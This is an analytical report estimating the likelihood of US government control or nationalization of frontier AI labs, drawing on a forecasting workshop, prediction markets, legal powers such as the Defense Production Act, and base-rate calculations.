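Published forecasts of US government control over advanced AI range from 3 percent to 78 percent, largely because forecasters were asked about very different events under the names "control" and "nationalization." The most careful forecast, from a 2025 workshop, gave a 34 percent chance that the US government would lead the project that builds the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold, and only a 4 percent chance of nationalization, narrowly defined. Several prediction markets give much higher figures, but very few people trade on most of them.

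### The 2025 workshop

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, ran the three-hour online workshop and published the results in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025). It invited 26 people from its list of 82 candidates, and 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters, and the other five were experts on US AI policy who had worked at places such as the Defense Department, the CIA and AI companies.

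IAPS asked forecasters to imagine that someone in the United States builds the first "AIR-10" system by the end of 2035. AIR-10 is an AI that makes leading teams working on new algorithms ten times as productive. The forecasters estimated the probability that a government-led project would build and acquire that system. A project is government-led only if the government decides whether and when training starts and stops, acquires the finished model, and can use it as it sees fit. A private contractor can do the work.

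This definition is demanding. A project would not count if the President could halt a company's training run but never did, and the company kept the model. A law that gave the government a copy of any militarily important model after a company had trained it would not count either. Nor would the Commerce Department's June 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable 5, because it restricted a finished model that the government never acquired.

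Each participant first wrote down probabilities and reasons independently. They then read one another's answers, looked at data on past innovations, discussed their disagreements and gave final estimates. IAPS averaged the answers and did not ask for a consensus.

### Who built earlier technologies

The data covered 35 innovations developed in the United States, grouped into five reference classes. For each innovation, IAPS asked whether the government had led the project.

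| Reference class | Government-led | Resemblance to advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | 40% | Affects many industries |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% | Hard to build, with an uncertain payoff |
| Dual-use technologies | 57% | Has both beneficial and harmful uses |
| Megaprojects costing over 0.1% of US GDP | 78% | May be extremely expensive |
| Past AI developments | 23% | Same field |

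IAPS also built a tool that let participants choose how much weight to give each class. With equal weights, it gave a 59 percent probability of a government-led project, with a 90 percent interval of 21 to 88 percent. This differs from the simple average of the five shares, 52 percent, because the tool estimates the effect of each feature separately and then combines them for a technology that has all five features.

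Three participants cited megaprojects as a reason to raise their forecasts. Megaprojects have the highest rate of any class, but they are the least convincing precedent on funding. One reason to expect governments to lead very expensive projects is that they have more money than any private actor, but AI labs have raised enormous sums from private investors. Past AI developments avoid this problem, though most cost far less than a frontier model does now and had little military value. A forecaster could defend using either class, and their rates differ by 55 percentage points.

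The larger difficulty with using the dataset to forecast a seizure is that it records who built a technology. The Manhattan Project counts as government-led because the government organized and paid for it, not because it took over a company's existing bomb project. One participant noted that the data contained no nationalizations. The dataset is therefore decent evidence about how often Washington runs technology projects, but almost no evidence about how often it takes them over.

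### What the participants predicted

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Any government-led project | 34% |
| Government coordinates two or more labs in one project | 14% |
| One company builds the system under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| A government lab builds it from start to finish | 4% |
| Nationalization: the project starts at a private lab and a government lab finishes it | 4% |
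| Legal compulsion: the government forces a company to build it | 3% |

The average 90 percent interval for the overall figure was 11 to 61 percent. IAPS defined the interval as the range in which a participant expected the estimate of an ideal forecaster with all available information to fall. The policy experts averaged 40 percent and the professional forecasters 28 percent. Participants gave a 46 percent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control the project if the government led it.

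The 4 percent for nationalization covers only a government takeover of a lab during the final push to AIR-10. A lab taken over before that push would count as a government lab, and a merger of two seized labs would count as a consortium. If the government took over a lab just after the lab finished training, the project would not count as government-led, and two participants thought a takeover after training was more likely than one during it. The workshop therefore did not estimate the total chance of a seizure.

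The legal compulsion category is similarly limited to companies that the government forces to develop AIR-10. The Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic would not have qualified even if officials had carried it out, because it concerned existing models.

Four participants expected the government to prefer a supporting role, for instance because of pro-market principles or a lack of in-house expertise. Four thought AIR-10 might arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government could organize a project. The main counterargument, made by three participants, was that a Chinese lead, or the prospect of one, could push Washington to act. The obstacles participants cited to nationalization specifically were the political climate, the risk of stifling innovation, and the chance that employees would resign in protest.

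The participants' forecasts changed little after they saw the evidence and discussed it. Eight of the eleven raised their overall forecast because of the historical data, but only slightly. IAPS found that the average change was small and that initial forecasts explained about 90 percent of the variation in final ones (an R² of 0.9). The average interval was about 50 percentage points wide both before and after the discussion. The participants had started with different views of how Washington works, and those differences remained after three hours and 35 cases.

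### An earlier count of innovations

An earlier base-rate study examined how often the US government had controlled important innovations. It used a dataset by Bill Anderson-Samways that covers 1886 to 2023 and includes general-purpose, ambitious and dual-use technologies, the same three categories that IAPS later used. The study defined control as the government's ability to make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying the technology.

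The government controlled 7.7 of 27.5 innovations, or 28 percent. The counts are fractional because several parties shared control of some technologies. The rate was 35 percent for innovations from the world wars and the Cold War and 19 percent for those from peacetime. It was 38 percent for projects that would cost over a billion dollars when scaled to today's economy and 24 percent for cheaper ones. Counting each expensive project three times, because advanced AI will probably be expensive too, raises the overall rate to 31 percent. The rate did not clearly decline over time. The expensive group contains only eight cases, and the wartime and peacetime groups contain 15.5 and 12, so chance could easily produce differences of this size.

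The study's 28 percent is well below the workshop's 40 to 63 percent for the same three categories. Much of the gap probably comes from which cases each one included. IAPS removed innovations that were not developed solely in the United States, such as nanotechnology and the Human Genome Project, because its question assumed that the United States would develop the technology first. The earlier study kept such cases, which lowers the share that the US government controlled. Because the two results share many cases, they do not independently confirm each other.

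A reader of the earlier study objected that it recorded no government control over the airplane, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman all worked for the government in the Second World War. The reader made the same objection about the decoding of the human genome, which the government had started, largely funded and directed. The reader also complained that the study's list mixed broad fields, such as nanotechnology, with very specific results in virology.

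The reply was that the airplane's inventors were the Wright brothers, who had no government affiliation at the time. The critic answered that on this logic nobody should expect government control of AI, because Warren McCulloch, Walter Pitts and Frank Rosenblatt had already invented neural networks with minimal government involvement. (Even that example is arguable, since the US Navy funded Rosenblatt's work.)

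The critic has the stronger argument. Private inventors flew the first airplane, and the government became the dominant customer once airplanes mattered in war. Frontier AI is already past the invention stage, so the relevant question is how often governments gain control of a technology that private firms have already developed, which neither dataset measures.

### Prediction markets

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' probability estimates. Manifold is a market where people bet play money, and Kalshi is an exchange where they bet real money. On Kalshi, a price of 40 cents for a contract that pays one dollar implies a probability of about 40 percent.

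The largest group of forecasters answered Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), which covers any American AI company or project before 2029. In November 2025, 82 forecasters put the probability at 20 percent. By June 2026, there were 111 forecasters, and Metaculus showed 23 percent.

Kalshi's contract pays out if the government takes "operational control" of any private AI company or project before 2030. PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company* lists the price as 37 percent on March 18, 2026, and Octagon AI lists it as 40 percent in June. Only 419 contracts had changed hands. With so little trading, one or two traders can move the price, which fell nine points on one day in April and regained them two days later for no apparent reason.

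The resolution rules matter because Manifold's questions count different things as government control. *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* requires federal "ownership or control" of a leading lab. *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027* also counts a power to override the company's board and executives on core business decisions or on the development or deployment of its models. *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* has separate rules for "hard" nationalization, which start with majority ownership, and "soft" nationalization, and any hard case also counts as soft. A similar Metaculus question, *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030* (2024), attracted three people. CoinRithm's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030* tracks an older Manifold market.

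| Event | Deadline | Probability | Participants | Date of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of any US AI company or project (Metaculus) | Before 2029 | 23% | 111 | June 2026 |
| Operational control of any private AI company or project (Kalshi) | Before 2030 | 40% | 419 contracts | June 2026 |
| Nationalization of a top US lab (Manifold) | By 2030 | 65% | 39 | June 2026 |
| Functional control of Anthropic (Manifold) | End of 2027 | 14% | 4 | April 2026 |
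| Ownership or control of a major lab (Manifold) | Before 2029 | 23% | 9 | September 2025 |
| Hard nationalization of a listed lab (Manifold) | By 2030 | 47% | 9 | September 2025 |
| Soft nationalization of a listed lab (Manifold) | By 2030 | 78% | 9 | September 2025 |
| Soft nationalization of any frontier lab (Metaculus) | Before 2030 | 75% | 3 | October 2025 |

The hard and soft figures on Manifold differ by 31 points. The market, companies and deadline are the same, so the whole difference comes from the definition.

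Manifold's traders put the chance that a top lab is nationalized at 65 percent, while Metaculus' forecasters put the chance of a government taking control of any AI company or project at 23 percent. Nationalizing a top lab is the narrower event and should be less likely, so definitions alone do not explain the gap. Even if Manifold's deadline runs to the end of 2030, two years after the one on Metaculus, both figures can be right only if a takeover in 2029 or 2030 is more likely than not, given that none has happened by then. A simpler explanation is that Manifold's 39 traders, who were betting play money, made a poor forecast or were thinking of something much milder than nationalization.

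Forecasters give lower probabilities when asked whether a government will build the most advanced systems. In late 2024, 69 people on Metaculus gave a 12 percent chance that the research group that develops the first AGI would belong to a nationalized organization. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) IAPS cites another Metaculus forecast of 13 percent for a government project developing "transformative AI", compared with its own forecast of 34 percent.

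Forecasters have also estimated the chance of measures far short of a takeover. In August 2025, 60 people answering Metaculus' *Will the US government mandate security clearance from the employees that lead* (2025) gave a 40 percent chance that the government would require clearances for research leaders at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic before 2028. Such a rule would give the government substantial say over whom a lab can employ, but most of the definitions in the table would probably not cover it.

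The June 2026 export order can fit one definition and not another. It was probably not operational control, because Anthropic's managers kept running the company. But it did override their decision to deploy two models, and a literal reader of Manifold's Anthropic question could argue that this was enough. The order easily fits a loose definition of soft nationalization. A forecaster could therefore have given 14 percent to one question and 78 percent to another while expecting the same events, because the questions used different definitions.

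Even the lower market figures are far above the historical rate of seizures. The record since 1953 implies an upper limit of about 0.2 percent per strategic technology company per year. For five labs from mid-2026 to the end of 2028, that limit comes to about 2.5 percent, compared with 23 percent on Metaculus. Forecasters may be counting milder forms of control, or they may think AI is unlike earlier technologies, but we can't tell which from the prices.

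A few short-term forecasts from 2026 have already been tested. In early March, soon after the Pentagon announced that it would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, bettors gave a 28 percent chance that the designation would stick, according to Astral Codex Ten's prediction-market column, *Mantic Monday*. One court later struck down one version of the designation and another upheld the other. A market tracking Anthropic's expected value when it goes public fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion but recovered within days, and the company's valuation did later rise. In June, while Fable 5 was offline, Manifold's traders put the chance that Europeans would regain access before July 1 at 51 percent, according to CoinRithm. Anthropic began restoring access on July 1, just missing that deadline. These cases suggest that markets can judge an existing dispute sensibly, but the cases are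 little help in judging a market's price on an event several years away.

### Three predictions compared with 2026

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected national security to force the leading labs into a single effort like the Manhattan Project. By AGI he means a system that compresses a decade of progress in AI algorithms into less than a year, which is almost the same as AIR-10. The workshop outcome closest to his prediction is the consortium, at 14 percent.

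*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a close partnership between the government and the leading American developer by 2027. Officials control key decisions about training and deployment, but the company's ownership does not have to change.

Cheng and Katzke argued in 2024 that national-security worries would drive the US government to take more control of AI labs, but that a new Manhattan Project was the wrong model. They thought outright nationalization was unlikely because the industry had more than $1 trillion of private funding, several labs were tightly integrated into some of the world's largest companies, and American policymakers believed that private competition had produced the country's lead. They also thought officials could get most of what they wanted with milder measures. They called this process soft nationalization and listed thirteen groups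 of measures, from reporting duties to full acquisition.

| Measure on Cheng and Katzke's list | Closest event in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Early government access to new models | June 2 executive order set up voluntary testing before release |
| Government approval of customers | June 12 license requirement for foreign users, then a list of trusted partners |
| Minority government stake | OpenAI reportedly offered 5%; no deal announced |
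| Government seats on a lab's board | None announced |
| Government approval of large training runs | None announced |

Cheng and Katzke's account fits 2026 best, because the government used several partial measures and seized nothing. But it fits partly because their concept is broad enough to cover almost any intervention short of a takeover, so the prediction deserves only modest credit for coming true. A reader raised this objection in 2024, noting that government contracts and some kinds of oversight are ordinary in many industries. Cheng and Katzke agreed that their term was a poor name for monitoring on its own.

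They also expected officials to add measures as concerns grew. In 2026 the government both added and withdrew measures, and it withdrew its strongest order after 18 days in return for promises. Their list shows officials restricting risky uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons and surveillance, but in the February dispute it was the company that wanted those restrictions. The Pentagon's main means of pressure, exclusion from contracts, is not among the thirteen groups.

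Aschenbrenner's deadline and the one in *AI 2027* have not passed, so neither prediction has failed. The idea of a national project reached Washington early, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024. But in late 2026 the leading labs were still competing as separate companies. The partnership in *AI 2027* looks closer to what has happened in one respect, since officials briefly controlled who could use Anthropic's newest models and persuaded another developer to limit a release. However, there is no public sign that they decided when any lab's training started or stopped, and the Pentagon spent much of the year in court against one of the leading developers instead of drawing closer to it.

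All three predictions treat national security as the main reason for government control. Cheng and Katzke mentioned bailouts but considered economic stability less relevant. Yet since 1952, the U.S. government has taken over large American companies only when they were in financial trouble, or at least when officials said they were. OpenAI's internal projections, first reported by The Information and cited by Fortune, put its losses at $44 billion between 2023 and 2029. Investors have covered such losses so far. If they stopped, a lab might ask the government for a rescue, which could give the government control it had not sought. The workshop's participants did not list this among their reasons for expecting a takeover.

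## Do takeover cases tell us anything about a domestic AI lab?

We can learn little from foreign takeover cases about how often the US government will act against an American AI lab, but rather more about how it would act. The government has several powers it can use without a takeover deal. Most let it restrict what a lab sells or require the lab to serve it before other customers. None clearly lets it take over a solvent lab without paying the owners, and a lab would be unusually hard to take over intact.

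### A rate per deal is not a rate per company

The rates in CFIUS's statistics are all per deal or per filing. To turn the 5.9 percent of deals that the government stopped into a yearly risk for one company, we would have to multiply it by the number of reviewable deals the company makes each year, which is zero for a lab that raises all its money from Americans.

In a takeover, American owners would also lose the company itself, whereas they lose only a buyer when a president blocks a purchase. They could sue for compensation, and they would have customers, employees and members of Congress on their side. Suirui, a foreign owner, did not have that support when it lost control of Jupiter Systems. Nexperia and British Steel also had foreign owners.

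The objection is right about the rates, and changing the denominator doesn't fix them. But the deal cases are still evidence of what officials consider dangerous. Officials blocked chip deals because they feared a rival state would gain know-how or control of supply. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order on Anthropic's models rested on a similar fear about foreign access, although Anthropic is American and nobody was trying to buy it.

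The cases also show how quickly a government's threshold for intervening can change. Britain reversed its policy on Huawei in six months, and American regulators suddenly revoked licenses that two Chinese carriers had held for nearly twenty years. A forecast based on an average over decades will be badly wrong just after such a shift, and one may already have happened in AI. In January 2026 the Pentagon told its officials to put "any lawful use" terms into all AI contracts within 180 days. By the end of February it was trying to cut Anthropic off from its military customers.

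In takeover cases, officials usually got their way by imposing conditions or threatening an order, and they seem to prefer similar methods with AI labs. thezvi's *Anthropic and the Department of War* reports that just before the Pentagon's February deadline, prediction markets gave a 23 percent chance that it would use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic and a 16 percent chance that it would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the first threat in favor of the second, which let officials act without making Anthropic do anything.

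Labs also make deals that officials can review. State-backed funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore have invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, and CFIUS can review even a minority stake if it comes with a board seat or access to sensitive technology. A lab that builds data centers abroad needs export licenses for the chips, and a merger with another large company would need to get past antitrust officials. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares in September 2026. A listing gives the government no new power over a company, but a listed lab would have to tell investors about an order that seriously affected its business. Such deals give officials chances to ask for something, but the 6 percent figure still can't be used as a rate for labs, because an objection to a Gulf fund's small stake would most likely lead to limits on the fund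 rather than on the lab.

### Powers that need no deal

| Power | What it could compel | What it probably could not | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, priority orders | Serving the government before other customers | A change to the product | Contract price |
| Defense Production Act, compelled contracts and allocation | Sale of an existing model; diversion of computing power | Retraining a model (contested) | Contract price |
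| Emergency economic powers | Cutting off foreign customers, investors or suppliers | Anything purely domestic | Usually none |
| Export controls | Cutting off foreign users and some foreign staff | An end to domestic sales or training | None |
| Government contracts | Whatever terms the lab accepts for the money | Anything, if the lab can do without the money | Contract price |
| 1948 draft law | Possession of a plant that refuses a military order | Control of a lab's ordinary commercial business | Fair rent |
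| Eminent domain | Transfer of shares, model weights or data centers | Staff to stay | Market value |

The Defense Production Act is the power people mention most often. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the act's main compulsion clause lets the president put government orders ahead of others. Agencies do this routinely, and for an AI lab it would mean giving the government the same model everyone else gets, only sooner. The clause also lets the president force a company to accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and to redirect vaccines and test kits during the pandemic, but courts have hardly tested it.

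A lab's defense would depend on whether the government was asking for an existing product or a new one. The act's regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, although the Commerce Department can decide otherwise. If the Pentagon demanded Claude without Anthropic's contractual limits on use, officials would say they were ordering the same model on different terms of sale, while Anthropic would say it sells no such product. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation favors the government here, though neither side is certain to win.

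A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its refusals would be weaker, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which one magistrate judge rejected because Congress had not granted that authority. The Pentagon would start from a better position, because the FBI was relying on a much vaguer law. Forced retraining also raises an unsettled First Amendment question, since a company's choices about how its model behaves may count as protected expression. Disobeying an order under the act is a crime, so a lab would probably comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order within days.

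The allocation power could do more damage if officials used it on computing power. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that the government could claim so much of the supply that nobody outside a government project could train a frontier model. The labs would still belong to their shareholders, but the effect would be close to nationalization. The paper adds that the feasibility of this is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Labs are exposed because they rent much of their computing power from a few cloud companies, so officials would need to give orders only to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, not to the labs.

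Congress must periodically renew most of the Defense Production Act. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two lapses in the last 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025. The main powers were due to expire again on September 30, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a House bill that would extend them by five years but put new conditions on the compulsion clause. EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) reports that Trump invoked the act on October 22 to expand petroleum capacity, so at least some of its powers were apparently still in force. The act's power to review foreign deals never expires, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*.

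This need for renewal gives Congress leverage over the president. In February Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the act against American companies would destroy bipartisan support for it (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026)). *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026) reports that recent presidents have mostly used the act to subsidize industries they favor. An administration that wants to keep doing that has a reason not to risk losing the law in a fight with one lab.

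Emergency economic powers give a president only limited control over a domestic company. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Trump tried to use against TikTok in 2020, lets a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. He could use it to freeze a foreign fund's shares in a lab or forbid the lab to serve foreign customers, but not to make the lab work for the Pentagon, because that contract would be between two American parties. The act's exemption for informational materials, which helped TikTok in court, might also protect a chatbot's text. In early 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, and Rozenshtein reads the decision as a sign that judges distrust claims of vast power based on ambiguous wording.

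Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closer to the 1918 seizure of the Bell telephone system. It lets a president who proclaims a war, or the threat of one, take control of wire communication facilities in return for compensation. Nobody has tested whether a data center running AI models is such a facility. The seizure power in the Selective Service Act of 1948 covers goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces. A custom military model might qualify, but the commercial version of Claude almost certainly would not.

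Export controls can stop a product overnight, as they did in June 2026, but they cannot directly stop a lab from training a model or selling it to Americans. They could still slow its research by keeping foreign employees away from the models. The controls exempt permanent residents but apply to researchers on work visas, and the labs employ many such researchers.

### The price of ownership

Eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use, is the government's only ordinary route to full ownership of a domestic AI lab. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, which normally means market value. Congress would probably have to pass a law to authorize and fund the purchase. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era*. That is more than twelve times the combined value of the 48 government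 stakes announced by early November.

An order usually costs the government nothing. The Commerce Department owed Anthropic no payment for the 18 days its models were offline, and a rule that limits a product without destroying its value is rarely a taking that requires compensation. Officials can therefore control a lab's releases almost for free, while buying the lab would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. This is probably the best reason to expect the government to direct labs instead of seizing them.

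A lab's price could fall. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that cloud companies have inflated lab valuations by investing in labs that spend the money on those companies' computing services. Amazon reported that the $8 billion it had put into Anthropic was worth $60.6 billion by February 2026, a figure based partly on its own internal models. If investors stopped believing these valuations, a lab could become cheap just when it needed a rescue. So although high valuations protect labs from a forced purchase, a lab that depends on private capital could still need a bailout that comes with conditions.

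### Could a government keep a lab running?

A government that bought a lab would own its model weights, data centers and code, but it might not get the tacit knowledge needed to build the next model, meaning skills that the staff have not written down and often could not. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier lab, gives the fullest version of this argument. Labs have no fixed method for building a better model, and success depends on the judgment of a small number of researchers, many of them already rich. California law lets them move to a competitor whenever they like. Meta offered researchers tens of millions of dollars each to leave its rivals and had still not caught up with the leaders by early 2026.

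jhallard imagines the government escalating its demands on one lab. It first obtains an existing model, which falls behind the competition within a few months. It then wins access to the newest model, finds that the model itself refuses some military tasks, and forces the lab to train a version that does not. Work slows down, and a few senior researchers leave. Investors start to price in political risk, so the lab can no longer raise enough to pay for the computing power it has ordered. The government guarantees the debts in return for board seats and more classified work, which slows the lab further. By the end it controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

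The story is invented, and its prediction that a public fight with the government would frighten investors already looks doubtful, since Anthropic's valuation rose after the Pentagon blacklisted it. The prediction that staff would resign remains untested because the government never forced them to build anything. Kobrin's research on expropriation gives the story some independent support, since governments rarely gained much from taking over manufacturers that depended on a parent company for new technology.

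Staff might also react differently depending on what the government orders. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development, and *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites reporting that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models are no longer safe to release. Such employees might resign over a forced weapons project but welcome a forced delay.

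jhallard also points out that the labs are trying to automate their own research. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce. If it came to depend on 15 executives supervising automated systems, it would look more like an ordinary defense contractor, and governments have long experience of managing those. A patient government could simply wait. If this is right, the chance of a successful takeover rises each year, and a forecaster should not assume a constant annual rate.

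### Military value and China

Military value gives the government a reason to want access to the best models, but it could also get AI without controlling any lab. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that a state is better off with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because no vendor can withdraw them. But the best closed models are more capable. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes British and American government tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model released in July 2026. In 41 attempts to exploit recent flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the most capable closed models did so about 20 times. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed a full attack once in ten tries, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The Pentagon therefore still has a reason to care what uses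 the leading labs allow, at least for cyber operations.

Rivalry with China gives the government reasons both to take control and to hold back. *How to pace the US frontier*, a post by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, puts the American lead at 4 to 8 months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, since Chinese labs learn a lot from American models. A takeover that delayed the top lab by six months could use up much of the lead it was meant to protect. But the project also says American labs are far from able to keep out state-backed spies. If China stole a frontier model, officials could decide private security had failed and impose their own, which would give them a say over who works at a lab and where its models run.

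### Proposals to let the government block training

No federal law lets officials forbid a training run on safety grounds, but Anthropic's chief executive proposed one on November 30, 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable but calls for the industry to slow down. Under Amodei's plan, as described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and evaluators inside each lab would have roughly the access of an employee. Companies would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic already waits 14. Legislation would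 also limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The testing rule matters most for government control. It would let officials block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei's earlier proposals did not go as far. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, would let the government block deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that under OpenAI's plan, published eight days before Anthropic's, the outside evaluator could not even block deployment.

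David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the many small companies that customize models cannot. This is a good objection to a law that covers every model. It is weaker against Amodei's, which is aimed at frontier developers, though much would depend on where Congress drew that line. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, but that is an argument for regulating more companies, which strengthens Sacks's point about cost.

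Karpf makes a different criticism, that a company winning the race should not be trusted to design its own limits. Amodei says that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, so the two disagree less about whether a law is needed than about who should write it.

The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already make labs slow down, but concedes that some of its proposals may need Congress. One proposal would require labs to spend perhaps 70 percent of their computing power on serving customers and 25 percent on published safety research. Another would let them use only models at least nine months old to automate AI research. A more flexible version would have outside assessors estimate each lab's risk and hold it below a limit. The project warns that a hostile government could use these estimates to punish a company it dislikes, while a fixed share of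 computing power applies to everyone. Judge Lin has already found that officials punished Anthropic for its criticism. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to guard against such retaliation.

A training-block law would also weaken the objection to using deal statistics. Officials would review each new frontier model and clear it, clear it with conditions or stop it, much as CFIUS does with a purchase. Researchers could then calculate how often officials intervened as a share of the models reviewed. Few CFIUS reviews end in a formal prohibition, and many more end in conditions or a withdrawal. That pattern would be a reasonable first guess for AI models, though an uncertain one, since labs would submit far fewer models than foreign buyers submit deals.

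Such a law is not close to passing. The leading labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, but Congress had passed nothing by early December. Democrats take control of both chambers in January and say AI will be a priority. Steven Cohen, a Columbia professor quoted by Stanton, expects Trump to veto any regulation they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may cooperate after seeing what voters thought of their inaction.

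### Chinese labs

A Chinese lab has no equivalent of the transfer objection. The state already reviews each public AI service before launch, so it can block one without a sale or a new law. A 2017 law requires Chinese organizations to assist national intelligence work, and a 2010 law lets the state requisition civilian resources when it mobilizes for war. Anthropic temporarily stopped a national-security order in a California court, but Chinese companies have little prospect of doing the same, although they can sue. The Chinese state can also keep founders in the country, as it did with those of Manus, whereas American researchers who dislike an order can move to a competitor.

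Beijing has nevertheless allowed companies such as Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, to publish their model weights, which officials cannot recall once people abroad have downloaded them. Beijing has much more power over its labs than Washington has over American ones, but it does not always use that power to keep control of the technology. A low count of seizures is more informative about the United States, where a takeover would require officials to find a legal basis, pay the owners and persuade the staff to stay.

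## What probabilities do the counts give?

Counts starting in 2023 imply a 26 to 39 percent chance that a given American frontier lab will receive a binding government order about its products between 2027 and the end of 2030. The chance that the government seizes that lab ranges from about 0.1 to 10 percent, depending mostly on which past companies are included in the denominator. These figures rest on very few events, so they depend heavily on the assumptions behind them.

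### From a count to a probability

Suppose an event happens at a steady average rate. The chance that it does not happen at all over some number of years is exp(−rate × years), where exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore:

P = 1 − exp(−rate × years)

At a rate of 0.1 events a year, the probability of at least one event in four years is 33 percent. Multiplying 0.1 by four would give 40 percent, which is too high because some of the expected events are repeats.

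The obvious way to estimate the rate is to divide the number of events by the exposure, meaning the total time in which an event could have happened. For AI developers, the unit of exposure is the lab-year, one lab observed for one year. Dividing this way fails when nothing has happened yet. In May 2026 the US government had never restricted access to a lab's finished model, but a rate of zero would have meant that it never could. A common repair is to add half an event:

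rate = (events + 0.5) / exposure

Statisticians derive this rule from the Jeffreys prior, a standard assumption about an unknown rate before seeing any data. The extra half barely changes the estimate for something that has happened nine times, but it makes up a third of the estimate after one event and all of it after none.

The formula is exact only if the rate never changes, every company faces the same rate, and one event does not make another more likely. None of these conditions quite holds for AI labs.

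### Orders to a lab

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, observed from 2023 to 2026, give 20 lab-years. (The true figure is slightly lower, because xAI launched during 2023 and a few weeks of 2026 remain.)

The export order of June 12, 2026 clearly counts as direction. The Pentagon's March designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk is harder to classify, because it restricts only one group of customers. One event is therefore the better count, but two is defensible.

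With one event, the rate is 1.5/20, or 0.075 a year, and a given lab has a 26 percent chance of receiving an order over four years. With two events, the rate is 0.125 a year and the chance is 39 percent. The chance that at least one of the five labs receives an order over the same period is 78 percent with one event and 92 percent with two.

A single event is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 0.009 to 0.2 a year, or a 3 to 54 percent chance over four years. Averaging over all the possible rates, instead of using one best guess, lowers the estimate for a given lab only from 26 to 24 percent. The estimate for at least one of the five labs falls more, from 78 to 65 percent, because uncertainty about the rate matters more when the forecast covers as many lab-years as the data do.

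The larger problem is that the events are clustered. The designation and the export order both hit Anthropic, 101 days apart and under the same administration. If events hit the five labs at random, the second would hit the same lab as the first 20 percent of the time. Two events placed at random in a four-year period would fall within 101 days of each other 13 percent of the time. The chance of both is about 3 percent. That figure overstates the evidence, because people who look for a pattern afterwards usually find one, but it is still a reason to doubt that the two events were independent.

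If Anthropic has its own rate, the average of 26 percent is too low for Anthropic and too high for the other four labs. Anthropic's one order in four lab-years gives a rate of 0.375 a year, or a 78 percent chance of at least one order over the next four years. The other four labs had no orders in 16 lab-years, which gives each of them a rate of 0.031 a year, or a 12 percent chance over the same period.

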